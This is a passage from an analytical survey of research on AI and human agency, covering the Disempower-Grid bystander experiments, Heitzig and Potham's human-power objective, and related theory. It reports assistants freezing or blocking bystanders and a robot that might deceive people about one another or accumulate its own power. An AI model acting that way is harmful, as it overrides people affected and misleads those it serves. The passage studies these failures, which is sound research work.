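In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more candidates didn't substantially change the share of disempowering replies. So this reward model, unlike raw thumbs-up ratings, didn't clearly favour them. It didn't consistently penalise them either, and a developer who wants the assistant to stop giving them would have to add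 that incentive deliberately.

### Feeling more capable

Users' own accounts are much more positive. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The Google-funded study ran from April to July 2025 and included video diaries and two-hour interviews in people's homes and offices.

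Most participants felt AI had made them better able to shape their lives. A father in Singapore had learned enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians knew their subject. A German flight attendant had become a DJ. This feeling mattered more to them than the chatbot's reliability. One business owner used a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly replied that the presentation was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult.

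Beacock and colleagues distinguish feeling capable from being capable. Some participants worried about this too, including one who noticed himself turning to a chatbot to add up a simple sum. Few felt any more able to influence employers, governments or the development of AI. Because the participants were a small group of enthusiastic users, the study can't show how common these experiences are.

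People whose lives were least stable reported the largest gains, but in the Claude.ai data, more vulnerable users had higher rates of disempowerment potential. Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her to leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A classifier designed to detect people handing value judgements to an AI might well flag her conversations, while Angela would say that the chatbot gave her back control of her life. Either could be right, and deciding between them requires knowledge of her circumstances and values that neither a transcript nor an interview fully provides.

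### Developers' published rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people's choices. These rules affect how the models behave because, as Sharma and colleagues note, developers often generate training data from them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the update adds default behaviours to support it. OpenAI had already said in an earlier announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, that AI should empower people to explore, debate and create.

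OpenAI's Model Spec combines support for human choice with learning what people want, within limits that OpenAI and the developers of each application set. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection of the Spec explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out someone's preferences.

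Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly combines preserving choice with inferring values. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions Claude wouldn't make, and to encourage independent thinking. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This test is sensible and more flexible than HumanAgencyBench's, but Claude can apply it only by predicting what the person would think on reflection.

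Both sets of rules leave difficult cases to the model's judgement. If an exhausted user asks an assistant to decide whether they should quit their job, being faithful to the request favours giving an answer, but supporting the user's agency may favour handing the decision back. Examples could show a model where to draw the line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that several principles already settle many of the added examples, so these don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict.

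## Sharing power among users, bystanders and populations

Opening door B for someone in the hallway can disturb the person asleep inside. When several people share a space, the designer has to decide whose options count and how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Bystanders in Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, to find out how often helping one person reduces someone else's control. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each plan a path to a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. An assistant that moves the boxes learns to help the user, and nothing in its reward refers to the bystander.

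Let J_B(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting slightly less, when the assistant follows policy π. The bystander's loss is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

where π_A is the trained assistant's policy and π_ref is a reference policy. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero. In the experiments, the reference was an assistant that acted at random.

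To estimate the bystander's empowerment, the experiments simulated three steps for each move the bystander could make next. The bystander moved at random after that first move, and everyone else moved at random throughout. The estimate was how much knowing the first move helped predict the square where the bystander ended up. This measures short-range freedom of movement, and it doesn't depend on the bystander's habits or on what the trained assistant would do next.

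Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, the user started boxed in. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to get the user to their goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
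| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Chance could easily explain the gaps in the top two rows, but not those in the bottom two. Yang and colleagues call the second method "goal inference", but according to an appendix, the assistant using it could see the user's goal. Wrong guesses about that goal therefore can't explain the 96% figure for the bystander.

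Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way. In the runs they examined, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. The other assistant has less reason to do this because its empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. If this is right, the bystander is protected by a shortcut in the software, and a more accurate estimate of the user's empowerment that accounted for the effects of freezing might restore the incentive.

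The percentages count any loss to bystanders, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50%. Several of the figures are close to that. They show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that these assistants tend to cause it. In the bottom row, the random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then. An assistant that never did so would look good by comparison, which may partly explain the 27%. The comparison also makes the 96% more striking, since the goal-directed assistant was worse for the bystander than freezing them at random.

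The harm took several forms. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it until the user came that way. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere on the grid, but left it there because the user's goal never appeared on the bystander's square.

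An earlier version of this work was titled *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). The current title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, fits the results better, because the goal-directed assistant had the higher rate in every row. The problem comes from serving one person in a shared space, whether the assistant pursues that person's goal or their empowerment.

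### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to train the assistant on J_U + J_B, the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

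Yang and colleagues give both people equal weight and acknowledge that the data don't determine the weights. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which may be realistic in a shared kitchen but hardly in a railway station.

Another weakness of adding up bits is that the total doesn't depend on how they are distributed. Two people with 2 bits each have the same total as one person with 4 bits and another with none. An assistant that maximises the total would take away the bystander's last choice if the user gained slightly more than the bystander lost.

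### One person's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an objective for a robot that acts among any number of people. Their *A Fair Objective* (2026) reworked it and derived more of it from axioms. The objective is a series of formulas, each feeding into the next.

The chain starts with the chance that a person would attain a goal *g* if they pursued it. A goal is a set of states. If the current state *s* is in *g*, then C(s, g) = 1. If the world has reached a final state outside *g*, C is 0. Otherwise

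C(s, g) = γ_h · 𝔼[C(s′, g)]

where γ_h is a number slightly below 1 that makes delay count against a goal. If the person needs two steps to reach room C, gets there 90% of the time, and γ_h is 0.99, then C(s, g) is 0.99² × 0.9, or about 0.88. The average is over what the person would do given that goal, what other people do given all the goals *they* might have, and what the robot does.

One person's power combines these chances over all possible goals:

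I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Suppose the person is in the hallway, and their possible goals are to be in the hallway, in room B or in room C. Ignoring the discount for delay, if they can reach either room for certain, their power is log₂(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.58 bits. If they reach the room they want only half the time and ζ is 2, their power is log₂(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to some possible goal, so the person has always attained at least one goal, and their power, I, is never below 0.

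If the person always ends up in the wrong room and hasn't noticed the pattern, both rooms contribute 0 and the person's power is 0 bits. Their empowerment, however, is as high as if they always reached the right room.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this difference can be arbitrarily large. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. The robot can either give the person control of seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal, or let the person reach any of the four goals. The switches give 9 bits of empowerment and the second option about 3.7, so a robot maximising empowerment chooses the switches and leaves every goal out of reach. Human power is higher under the second option.

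Conversely, enough human power guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment if no outcome satisfies two goals at once. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that human power is a safe objective by itself, and they note that a robot could game the list of possible goals.

### Power across people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

where the sum is over everyone the robot affects and ξ, which is above 0, sets how strongly the formula counts inequality against a situation. At ξ = 1 each term is 1 divided by the person's effective number of attainable goals. With two people who have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and P is about −0.09.

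| User's power | Bystander's power | Aggregate P, with ξ at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |
| 20 bits | 0 bits | just below 0 |

An arrangement that gives two people one choice each between two options therefore ranks above any that leaves one of them with no choice, even if the other can attain a million goals. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in 2025 for this reason, and they connect it with the idea of minimal individual rights. Their 2026 paper does not specify a value for ξ.

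At higher levels of power the trade-offs are milder. If the bystander has 20 attainable goals and loses one, a user who also has 20 must gain two to make up for it, since one isn't quite enough. A user who already has 40 must gain five.

### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

P describes one moment. Over a whole future, Heitzig and Potham use

T = −log₂ Σ_u γ_r^u · 2^(−η · P(s_u))

where *u* counts the steps from now, γ_r makes later steps count for less, and η is above 0. The formula prefers steady power. With η at 1 and no discount, two moments with P at 1 give T = 0, while one moment at 2 followed by one at 0 gives about −0.32.

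The future is uncertain, so the robot averages over the ways it could go:

L(s) = −log₂ 𝔼[2^(−ρ · T)]

When ρ is above 0, L is higher for a safe future than for a gamble with the same average. For example, if ρ and η are 1 and only one moment remains, a guaranteed P of 1 gives L = 1, while a coin toss between a P of 2 and a P of 0 gives L = 0.68.

The robot then chooses each action *a* with probability

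π_r(a | s) ∝ 2^(β_r · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = −log₂ 𝔼[2^(−L(s′))]

Q is the long-term power that the action leads to, in bits, and β_r sets how strongly the robot favours the best action. At β_r = 5, an action that is one bit better than the only alternative is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, so the robot takes it 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise Q outright, because its model of the world may be wrong and their formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A maximiser could push those aspects to terrible values without affecting its score.

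Softness also makes the robot pick the worse action 3% of the time for no reason, and these small chances add up. If there were 32 bad actions, each worse than the good one by one bit, the robot would choose a bad one half the time.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham state conditions that each formula should meet and prove which formulas meet them. Some conditions are hard to object to, such as the one that adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining shouldn't change their power. Others have less obvious consequences. One requires the robot's ranking of situations to stay the same if everyone's chances of attaining every goal shrink by the same factor. This condition produces the exponents throughout their formulas.

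| Formula | What the axioms settle | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| C, attaining a goal | It depends on some kind of average over the next states | The plain discounted probability, and γ_h |
| I, one person's power | The logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | ζ, and the list of possible goals |
| P, power across people | The whole formula, with ξ above 0 | ξ |
| T, power over time | One of three forms | The form that prefers steady power, η and γ_r |
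| L, power under uncertainty | One of three forms | The form that penalises uncertainty, and ρ |
| π_r, the robot's policy | Little, beyond making better actions likelier | The formula, and β_r |

For C, Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest formula that fits. They suggest ζ = 2, partly because, if no goal counts as already attained, this value places a person who controls everything as far above zero as it places a person at the mercy of chance below it. The axioms don't require T or L to favour steadiness or safety, and would equally allow a robot that is indifferent to gambles with people's power or one that prefers them.

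The discount γ_r is also an ethical choice. One axiom requires the robot to prefer power sooner rather than later. If a step is a year and γ_r is 0.99, a shortfall of power a century from now counts about 37% as much as the same shortfall today. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present people would reject the axiom.

The order of the formulas also matters. The robot combines power across people at each moment before combining it across time, so it can't distinguish a permanent underclass from people taking turns. If the user always has 3 bits and the bystander always has 1, the score is the same as when they swap places every day. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power first, which can give the two cases different scores for suitable parameters. Their reasons for not using it are mainly practical. For example, the order they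 chose provides a figure for humanity's current power and is more common in the economics of climate change.

### Loyalty, population and the very powerful

The formula for P rests on an anonymity axiom, under which only the distribution of power matters and not who has it. Welfare economists use the same axiom to stop a planner from favouring their friends. Applied to an assistant, it oddly means that the person who bought the robot counts no more than a stranger in the same room. That would have protected the bystanders in Disempower-Grid, but few people would buy such a robot for their home.

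Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot works for its user, perhaps through an assistance game, but may only take actions that don't reduce long-term aggregate power. This is probably closer to what people expect of a human employee. But it wouldn't protect every bystander. If the user went from 1 bit to 3 while a bystander dropped from 3 bits to 2, P would rise, so the robot could still act.

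Anonymity also means that P doesn't depend on how people came by their power, or on whether someone deserved to lose a freedom or agreed to give it up. Suppose one person holds the keys to a building and has 3 bits, and another is locked inside with none. If the robot takes some of the keys away, the first has 2 bits and the second has 1, and P rises from about −0.17 to 0.42. That seems right if the first person is a kidnapper. But a robot following the formula would do the same to a prison guard, unless it predicted that the prisoner would go on to reduce other people's power.

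So reducing someone's power can be right under this objective, but only if it protects or increases someone else's power or that person's own power later. For example, Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. Since P rises with each person's power, the robot never gains by weakening a powerful person if no one else benefits.

The aggregate power measure P falls very little when a powerful person loses power. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, which gives people less weight the more power they have. At ξ = 1, cutting someone from 20 bits to 10, or from about a million attainable goals to a thousand, lowers P so little that raising a person with 2 bits by less than a hundredth of a bit makes up for it. This weighting is defensible as a guard against serving the powerful, but it would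 be a poor guide if the robot's estimate of who is powerful were wrong.

Heitzig and Potham have a separate axiom against inequality, but the axiom about the all-powerful newcomer and the rule about shrinking chances together already rule out a plain sum of bits. A designer who accepts those two rules also accepts a strong aversion to inequality.

The same axiom also has implications for who should exist. If a newcomer with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, a newcomer with less power must lower it. With 2 bits of power each, two people have a P of 1, three have about 0.42 and four have 0. A robot that could influence the birth rate would have a reason to reduce it, however well the new people would live. If people dropped out of the sum when they died, some deaths would raise P, so the designer has to keep the dead in the sum with no power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that population ethics,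 and the question of who counts as human, will cause problems in very large settings, as they do in welfare economics.

The protection of a person's last choice also fails when enough other people stand to gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* others who start with 1 bit each can outweigh taking one person from 1 bit to 0, provided *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this limits *k* to one other person. In a town of a million people with 1 bit each, the robot could take away one person's last choice if everyone else gained about 1.5 millionths of a bit.

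A designer could raise ξ to about 20, which protects that person against a million others. But suppose one person in the town has no choice at all and a million others have 10 bits each, or about a thousand attainable goals. With ξ at 20, the robot would reduce all million of them to 1 bit each to give the one person a second option. A small ξ would spare the crowd but let the robot sacrifice the individual for it. Measuring power instead of happiness doesn't avoid this trade-off, which utilitarians and their critics have long argued over.

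### Behaviour the formulas may encourage

Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot with this objective would do in several situations. It splits money equally between two people if each unit buys the same number of bits, but it concentrates a resource if dividing it would waste it. For example, if half a course of medicine does nothing and a full course gives one of two powerless patients 4 bits, P is −1 after an equal split and −0.09 if one patient gets the full course. Anonymity gives the robot no reason to prefer either patient, so it would have to pick at random.

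Because C depends on how well people can predict one another, the robot also has reasons to follow social norms and make binding commitments about its own behaviour. In single-person examples, it limits the size of menus, asks for confirmation, and usually lets the person pause it but not destroy it.

Predictability can also give the robot a reason to deceive people. Suppose two neighbours would both benefit from leaving their tools in a shared shed, but each expects the other to steal them. The robot could increase both neighbours' power by persuading each that the other is honest, whether or not that is true. Heitzig and Potham list this as a possible side effect and suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own.

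P does not include the robot's own power. If the robot does research and shares the results, but only it can understand most of them, it may gain far more power than anyone it helps. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when people gain power too. It seems more worrying if the robot might later malfunction or change hands, since people would then have only slightly more power than before while facing a much more powerful system.

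Heitzig and Potham haven't yet studied how much power people have over each other's power. They suggest in a footnote that designers could also measure groups' power to achieve shared goals. That would partly cover what Bales calls power-with, though the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the population.

### What researchers have tested

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper appears to contain the only published experiment with this objective. A robot and a person share a small grid, and a locked door separates the person from the square they want to reach. The robot isn't told which square that is and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The formulas can therefore produce a useful sequence of actions without any guess about the person's aim. Du and colleagues had already shown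 something similar with simpler measures, in a task where a computer assistant freed a person trapped behind blocks.

The experiment included only one person, so P was equal to ξ times that person's power. It therefore didn't test the part of the objective that deals with sharing power.

*A Fair Objective* contains no experiments but mentions a forthcoming companion paper on estimating the measures in larger worlds and testing the approach. That paper doesn't seem to have come out by early December 2026. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' November 2026 paper, which Heitzig co-wrote, also models only one person. Its simulations compare measures in random one-step choices and don't train a robot.

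The approach does offer a way to check on a deployed system. From records of use, an operator could estimate how often people get what they are after and how often they would have got it by chance. If people succeed 80% of the time and chance would give 20%, outcomes must carry at least 1.2 bits of information about which goal they were pursuing. A fall in that figure over several months could be a sign that users are losing control. But the operator needs to know what people were pursuing, and the approach is meant to work without that knowledge. The figure can also be above zero when people reliably get the wrong thing, so the operator has to check the success rate as well.

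Disempower-Grid would be a natural test of the full objective, but nobody seems to have tried it. In the layout where the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, the formula predicts that, other things being equal, the robot will first free whichever person has less choice, even if its own user has to wait.

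## Whether preserving choice avoids assumptions about values

The most serious objection to replacing a model of values with a measure of choice is that the measure itself depends on assumptions about values. Before a robot can free whichever person has less choice, it has to decide what counts as choice. To rank one set of options above another, it has to treat some options, or some differences between them, as more important than others, which is already a view about what matters to people. On this objection, a robot that measures choice by counting rooms still has a model of values, but never improves it.

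A robot could avoid judging which options matter more by ranking one set of options above another only when the first contains everything in the second and more. But it could then rarely rank any two sets. Even opening a door uses battery power and lets in a draught, so some outcome that was possible before no longer is. Whenever the robot acts, it gives up some options for others, so it has to judge their relative value.

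### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps made part of this objection precise in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Suppose someone ranks menus now and will pick one item from a menu later. The theorem covers rankings of a finite number of items that meet three conditions:

- The ranking compares every pair of menus and is transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
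- If adding some items to a menu gains nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu gains nothing either. In symbols, if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every C.

A ranking meets all three if and only if someone could produce it by listing possible future tastes, finding the best item on the menu for each taste, and adding up the results:

V(A) = Σₖ max over x in A of uₖ(x)

Here uₖ(x) is how good item *x* is under taste *k*. Counting rooms meets the conditions, and the matching list has one taste for each room, under which that room is worth 1 and all the others 0. So a robot that counts rooms acts exactly like one that believes the person will want just one room, thinks each room is equally likely to be the one, and expects them to mind being shut out of it equally, whichever room it is.

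A robot that ignores broom cupboards acts on a different belief. For this robot {B} ~ {B, cupboard}, so no taste on its list ranks the cupboard above B. Most people would not prefer the cupboard to B, but someone looking for a broom would.

The theorem shows what a ranking implies, whatever the reason for adopting it. A designer may count rooms because they think choice is good in itself, without considering future tastes. The robot would still open the same doors as one that relied on a guess about those tastes, and it would fail the same people. The formula also can't separate how likely a taste is from how much it matters. If room B has a weight of 2 and room C a weight of 1, the person may be twice as likely to want B, or may want it twice as much.

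Some measures of choice don't meet the second condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The variance that Du and colleagues used can fall when a new option lies between the existing ones. Human power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose, falls when a menu gets so long that people often pick the wrong item. They calculate that the best menu length for a noisily rational person is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six items when β and ζ are both 2. Their measure still makes an assumption about values, because it contains an explicit list of possible goals.

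### A guarantee about the average person

The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also depends on an assumption about what people want, namely that their possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states. Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least (e/β) · √(effective empowerment) if the robot looks far enough ahead.

The proof concerns a very distant future. Since every state stays reachable, one step today has no lasting effect on where the person will be by then. The step can still carry information about that future, but only through what it reveals about the person's reward function, which stays the same. So it can't carry more information about the distant future than it does about the reward function.

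The other half of the proof limits how much information a person's actions carry about their reward function. A noisily rational person acts differently under different reward functions only if they have something to gain by it, so this information is at most (β/e)² times the square of their average reward. Combining the two limits gives the guarantee.

The reward guarantee gets weaker as people become more rational (higher β). An effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of 0.54 when β is 1, but only 0.11 when β is 5, because a very rational person changes their actions even for a tiny gain.

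According to an appendix, the argument can work for other distributions of reward functions, but the robot then needs a correction term that favours the states people are likelier to want. A designer who doubts that the distribution is even therefore has to assume something about what people tend to want. The paper also suggests that the distribution could describe a population of people with different aims. On that reading, an average of 0.9 could mean that nine people in ten got everything they wanted and the tenth got nothing.

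### A list of possible goals

Heitzig and Potham's robot has a list of goals a person might have, and their neutrality axiom openly requires it to treat them all alike. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this has a Bayesian interpretation. If ζ is 1, human power is log₂ N plus log₂ of the chance that the person would attain a goal drawn at random from the N on the list. For example, a person who would attain each of four goals 90% of the time has a power of 2 + log₂ 0.9, or about 1.85 bits. Treating the goals alike therefore has the same effect as assuming they are equally likely.

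Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of goals from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would require statistics about human goals but no data about the particular person. They want independent researchers to challenge the whole approach, partly because training could produce a list that is convenient but inaccurate. They also mention a version without a separately chosen list. Its goals would presumably have to come from how the robot's world model divides up the world, and the designer would still have to choose that division.

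Their robot also needs a model of how people would act given each goal, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, g). Goal inference uses the same model, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish it. With this model and an equal weight on each goal, the robot could infer the person's goal using Bayes' rule, but it never updates the weights.

That protects the person heading for the noticeboard from a robot that becomes convinced they want B, but it doesn't protect anyone from a robot with a bad model of behaviour. If the robot wrongly expects people not to notice a sliding door, it will conclude that they can't reach the room behind it and will see no loss in locking the door.

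### Why a vague assumption may do less harm

Someone who favours preserving choice can accept all of this and still claim an advantage, because "people might want any of these rooms" is a much weaker assumption than "this person wants B", and being wrong about it may do less damage.

Suppose there are ten rooms and the robot can open five. If it picks five at random, anyone has a 50% chance of getting into the room they want. If it has a model of the person, it opens the five rooms it ranks highest, and the person nearly always gets in if the model is good and nearly never if the model has their tastes backwards. Treating the rooms alike is a vague assumption about what the person wants, which limits the harm from a bad model but also gives up the benefit of a good one.

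Preserving choice works better the more options the robot can keep open at once. If the robot can open all ten doors, it doesn't need to know which one the person wants. If it can open only one, the person has a 10% chance of getting the right door, and almost any evidence about what they want would improve on that. In the block-moving experiment by Du and colleagues, empowerment was more reliable than goal inference when the true goal was missing from the robot's list of possible goals. That experiment was close to the first case, since moving one block gave the person access to most of the grid.

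Preserving choice replaces specific assumptions about one person's aims with general assumptions about which differences matter to people and how people act, rather than avoiding assumptions altogether. This is an advantage because designers can check general assumptions in advance and on many people. But general assumptions can still be wrong for reasons other than being too specific about anyone's aims.

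### Splitting one state into many

Suppose a robot can unlock either a house's bedroom and kitchen or its library, and the person inside can also stay in the hall. If each room is one state, unlocking the bedroom and kitchen leaves the person three outcomes, while unlocking the library leaves two. A robot that measures choice by the number of outcomes therefore unlocks the bedroom and kitchen.

Suppose the robot gets better cameras, and its description of the library now records which of eight identical chairs the person is sitting in. Nothing has changed for the person, who doesn't care which chair they get. The table shows the scores in bits, with ζ at 2 and no discount for delay.

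| Measure | Bedroom and kitchen | Library, one state | Library, person picks a chair | Library, chair assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.58 | 1 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Human power, every state a goal | 1.58 | 1 | 3.17 | 0.17 |
| Human power, every room a goal | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot maximising empowerment switches to the library when the person can pick a chair, but ignores the chairs if someone else assigns them at random, because the person then has no control over them. If every state is a separate goal, human power gives the wrong result in both cases. The library counts as eight reliable goals when the person picks the chair, and as eight goals that the person would each attain only one time in eight when the chair is assigned. The average-reward guarantee has the same problem because it assumes an even spread of rewards. Counting the chairs separately raises the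 library's expected share of the total reward from a quarter to almost three-quarters.

Human power passes the neutrality test if the goals are defined as rooms to be in. But that means someone has already decided that "be in the library" counts as a goal and "be in the third chair" does not. The test can't settle which goals to include, because it applies only to goals already on the list.

In the switchboard example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot maximising empowerment makes the same error on a larger scale, preferring irrelevant switches to attainable goals. Seven on–off switches split each location into 2⁷ = 128 versions. The robot makes this mistake whenever there are more switches than goals, but human power avoids it because each goal includes all 128 versions of a room.

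Philosophers have long had similar trouble with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no evidence should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Suppose you know only that a square is at most two metres wide. If all widths are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is less than one metre wide. If all areas are equally likely, the chance is 25%.

Value learning also depends on how designers describe the world, so the test counts against both approaches. But a value learner can discover that the chairs are interchangeable by asking the person or noticing that they always take the nearest one. A robot that never considers what people want can't correct its description this way. It could learn to group similar states, as ESR's networks do, but those networks learn whatever helps predict the future, and a chair can be easy to predict without mattering to anyone.

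### Cannell's argument from the long run

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that an AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because nearly all values call for the same things in the long run. Knowledge, wealth, health and influence will help people get whatever they want for the distant future. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence* and usually worry about it because it gives a system with almost any goal a reason to seek power for itself. Cannell proposes that the system seek power for people instead.

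Let V(s) be how much a person truly values state *s*, P(s) their power in that state, and γ the discount factor for later steps. According to a rough formula in a comment under the post, as γ approaches 1, the plan that maximises Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ) approaches the plan that maximises Σₜ γᵗ · V(sₜ). Cannell accepts that this holds for a wide class of values, but not all.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and others, has the closest formal results. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, for most reward functions, the best plan keeps more options open. The paper defines "most" by counting every relabelling of the states equally, so this result also depends on how someone divided the world into states.

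Cannell also argues that people's values change and that errors in predicting them accumulate. A system that correctly accounted for this would end up with a maximum-entropy distribution over future values, which is the most spread-out distribution that fits the available information. Cannell holds that maximising empowerment is equivalent to serving that distribution, again for a wide class of values. This resembles Kreps's result, and Cannell offers it as a point in favour of empowerment. The eight chairs are a problem here too, because the most spread-out distribution depends on whether the chairs count as separate possibilities.

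The convergence argument is most convincing for the early part of a plan. Someone who wants to found a hospital in thirty years and someone who wants to race yachts have similar reasons to earn money and stay healthy now. Their plans diverge when they start spending. One commenter objected that the values furthest from empowerment also determine what kind of future people get. Cannell's answer is to use learned values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in the title. Someone then has to decide where the short term ends, and that depends on when people want to use what they have saved.

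Another commenter imagined a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have enormous effects, so their empowerment would be very high, but they couldn't control those effects. In a similar example from the post itself, some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive measure counts that money as already ours. Cannell suggests counting only what people could realistically work out how to do. That seems right, but it requires a model of how people think and act, much like the one in human power.

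### Knowing what resources are for

The commenter who worried about what kind of future people would get also could not think of a way to spend $1 trillion on empowering a pet turtle. It is hard to know what would give a turtle more power without knowing what the turtle might do with that power.

Two alignment researchers met the same difficulty in a forum exchange about value learning. One hoped that an AI system could learn people's intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, and would keep people's options open because it was unsure about those aims. The other replied that if the system learned only a value per gram for each resource in familiar situations, this would be little use in new ones. A general concept of a resource would be much more useful, but the second researcher doubted that a system could tell what resources were worth in a new situation without at least a rough idea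 of what people would ultimately use them for.

On a lifeboat, for example, a litre of fresh water is worth more than a kilogram of gold. A system can infer this only if it has the information that people need to drink and want to survive.

The first researcher largely agreed, and expected the system to know that people don't want to die, prefer happiness to suffering, and probably want conscious life to continue, but not to be able to turn this knowledge into a function to maximise. This is a sensible compromise, because a system that ranks resources needs some knowledge of what people want. Rough knowledge is enough in the lifeboat example, but it may not be enough to decide whether a scholarship or a plot of land would give a young person more options.

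### Relying on options when confidence falls

*Constructive Alignment* keeps a model of preferences and preserves options when that model is uncertain. It treats preferences as a changing part of the world's state, layered from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it within five limits.

Four of the limits concern effects on the person. The system should avoid setting the layers against each other, leaving the person with regrets, changing their preferences too far or too fast, and worsening factual errors that shape what they want. The fifth applies when estimates of the person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable. The lower the confidence in these estimates, the more the system should favour policies that preserve or expand what the person can do.

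This goes further than ordinary caution, which depends only on uncertainty. If someone's preferences had swung back and forth for weeks, the system would keep their options open even if it knew exactly what they wanted today. Options here also include the person's freedom to develop different beliefs and preferences, which gives the system a reason not to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Counting open doors gives it no such reason. But the rule still wouldn't help the person heading for the noticeboard, because their preferences are stable and consistent and the robot is fairly confident that they want B.

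The other four limits have formulas. One caps how far a person's expected preferences may drift from what they would have been under a baseline policy. The fifth is described only in words, so a designer would have to decide how to measure options and how quickly to shift towards them as confidence falls. The designer also has to choose the baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and the influence of a human tutor in another. *Constructive Alignment* openly treats these decisions as value judgements, so it doesn't offer a way to avoid them.

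### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ask how empowerment, which ignores goals, relates to human power, which depends on them. They connect the two through *goal revelation*, the information that events carry about which goal a person was pursuing. If the possible goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them, then

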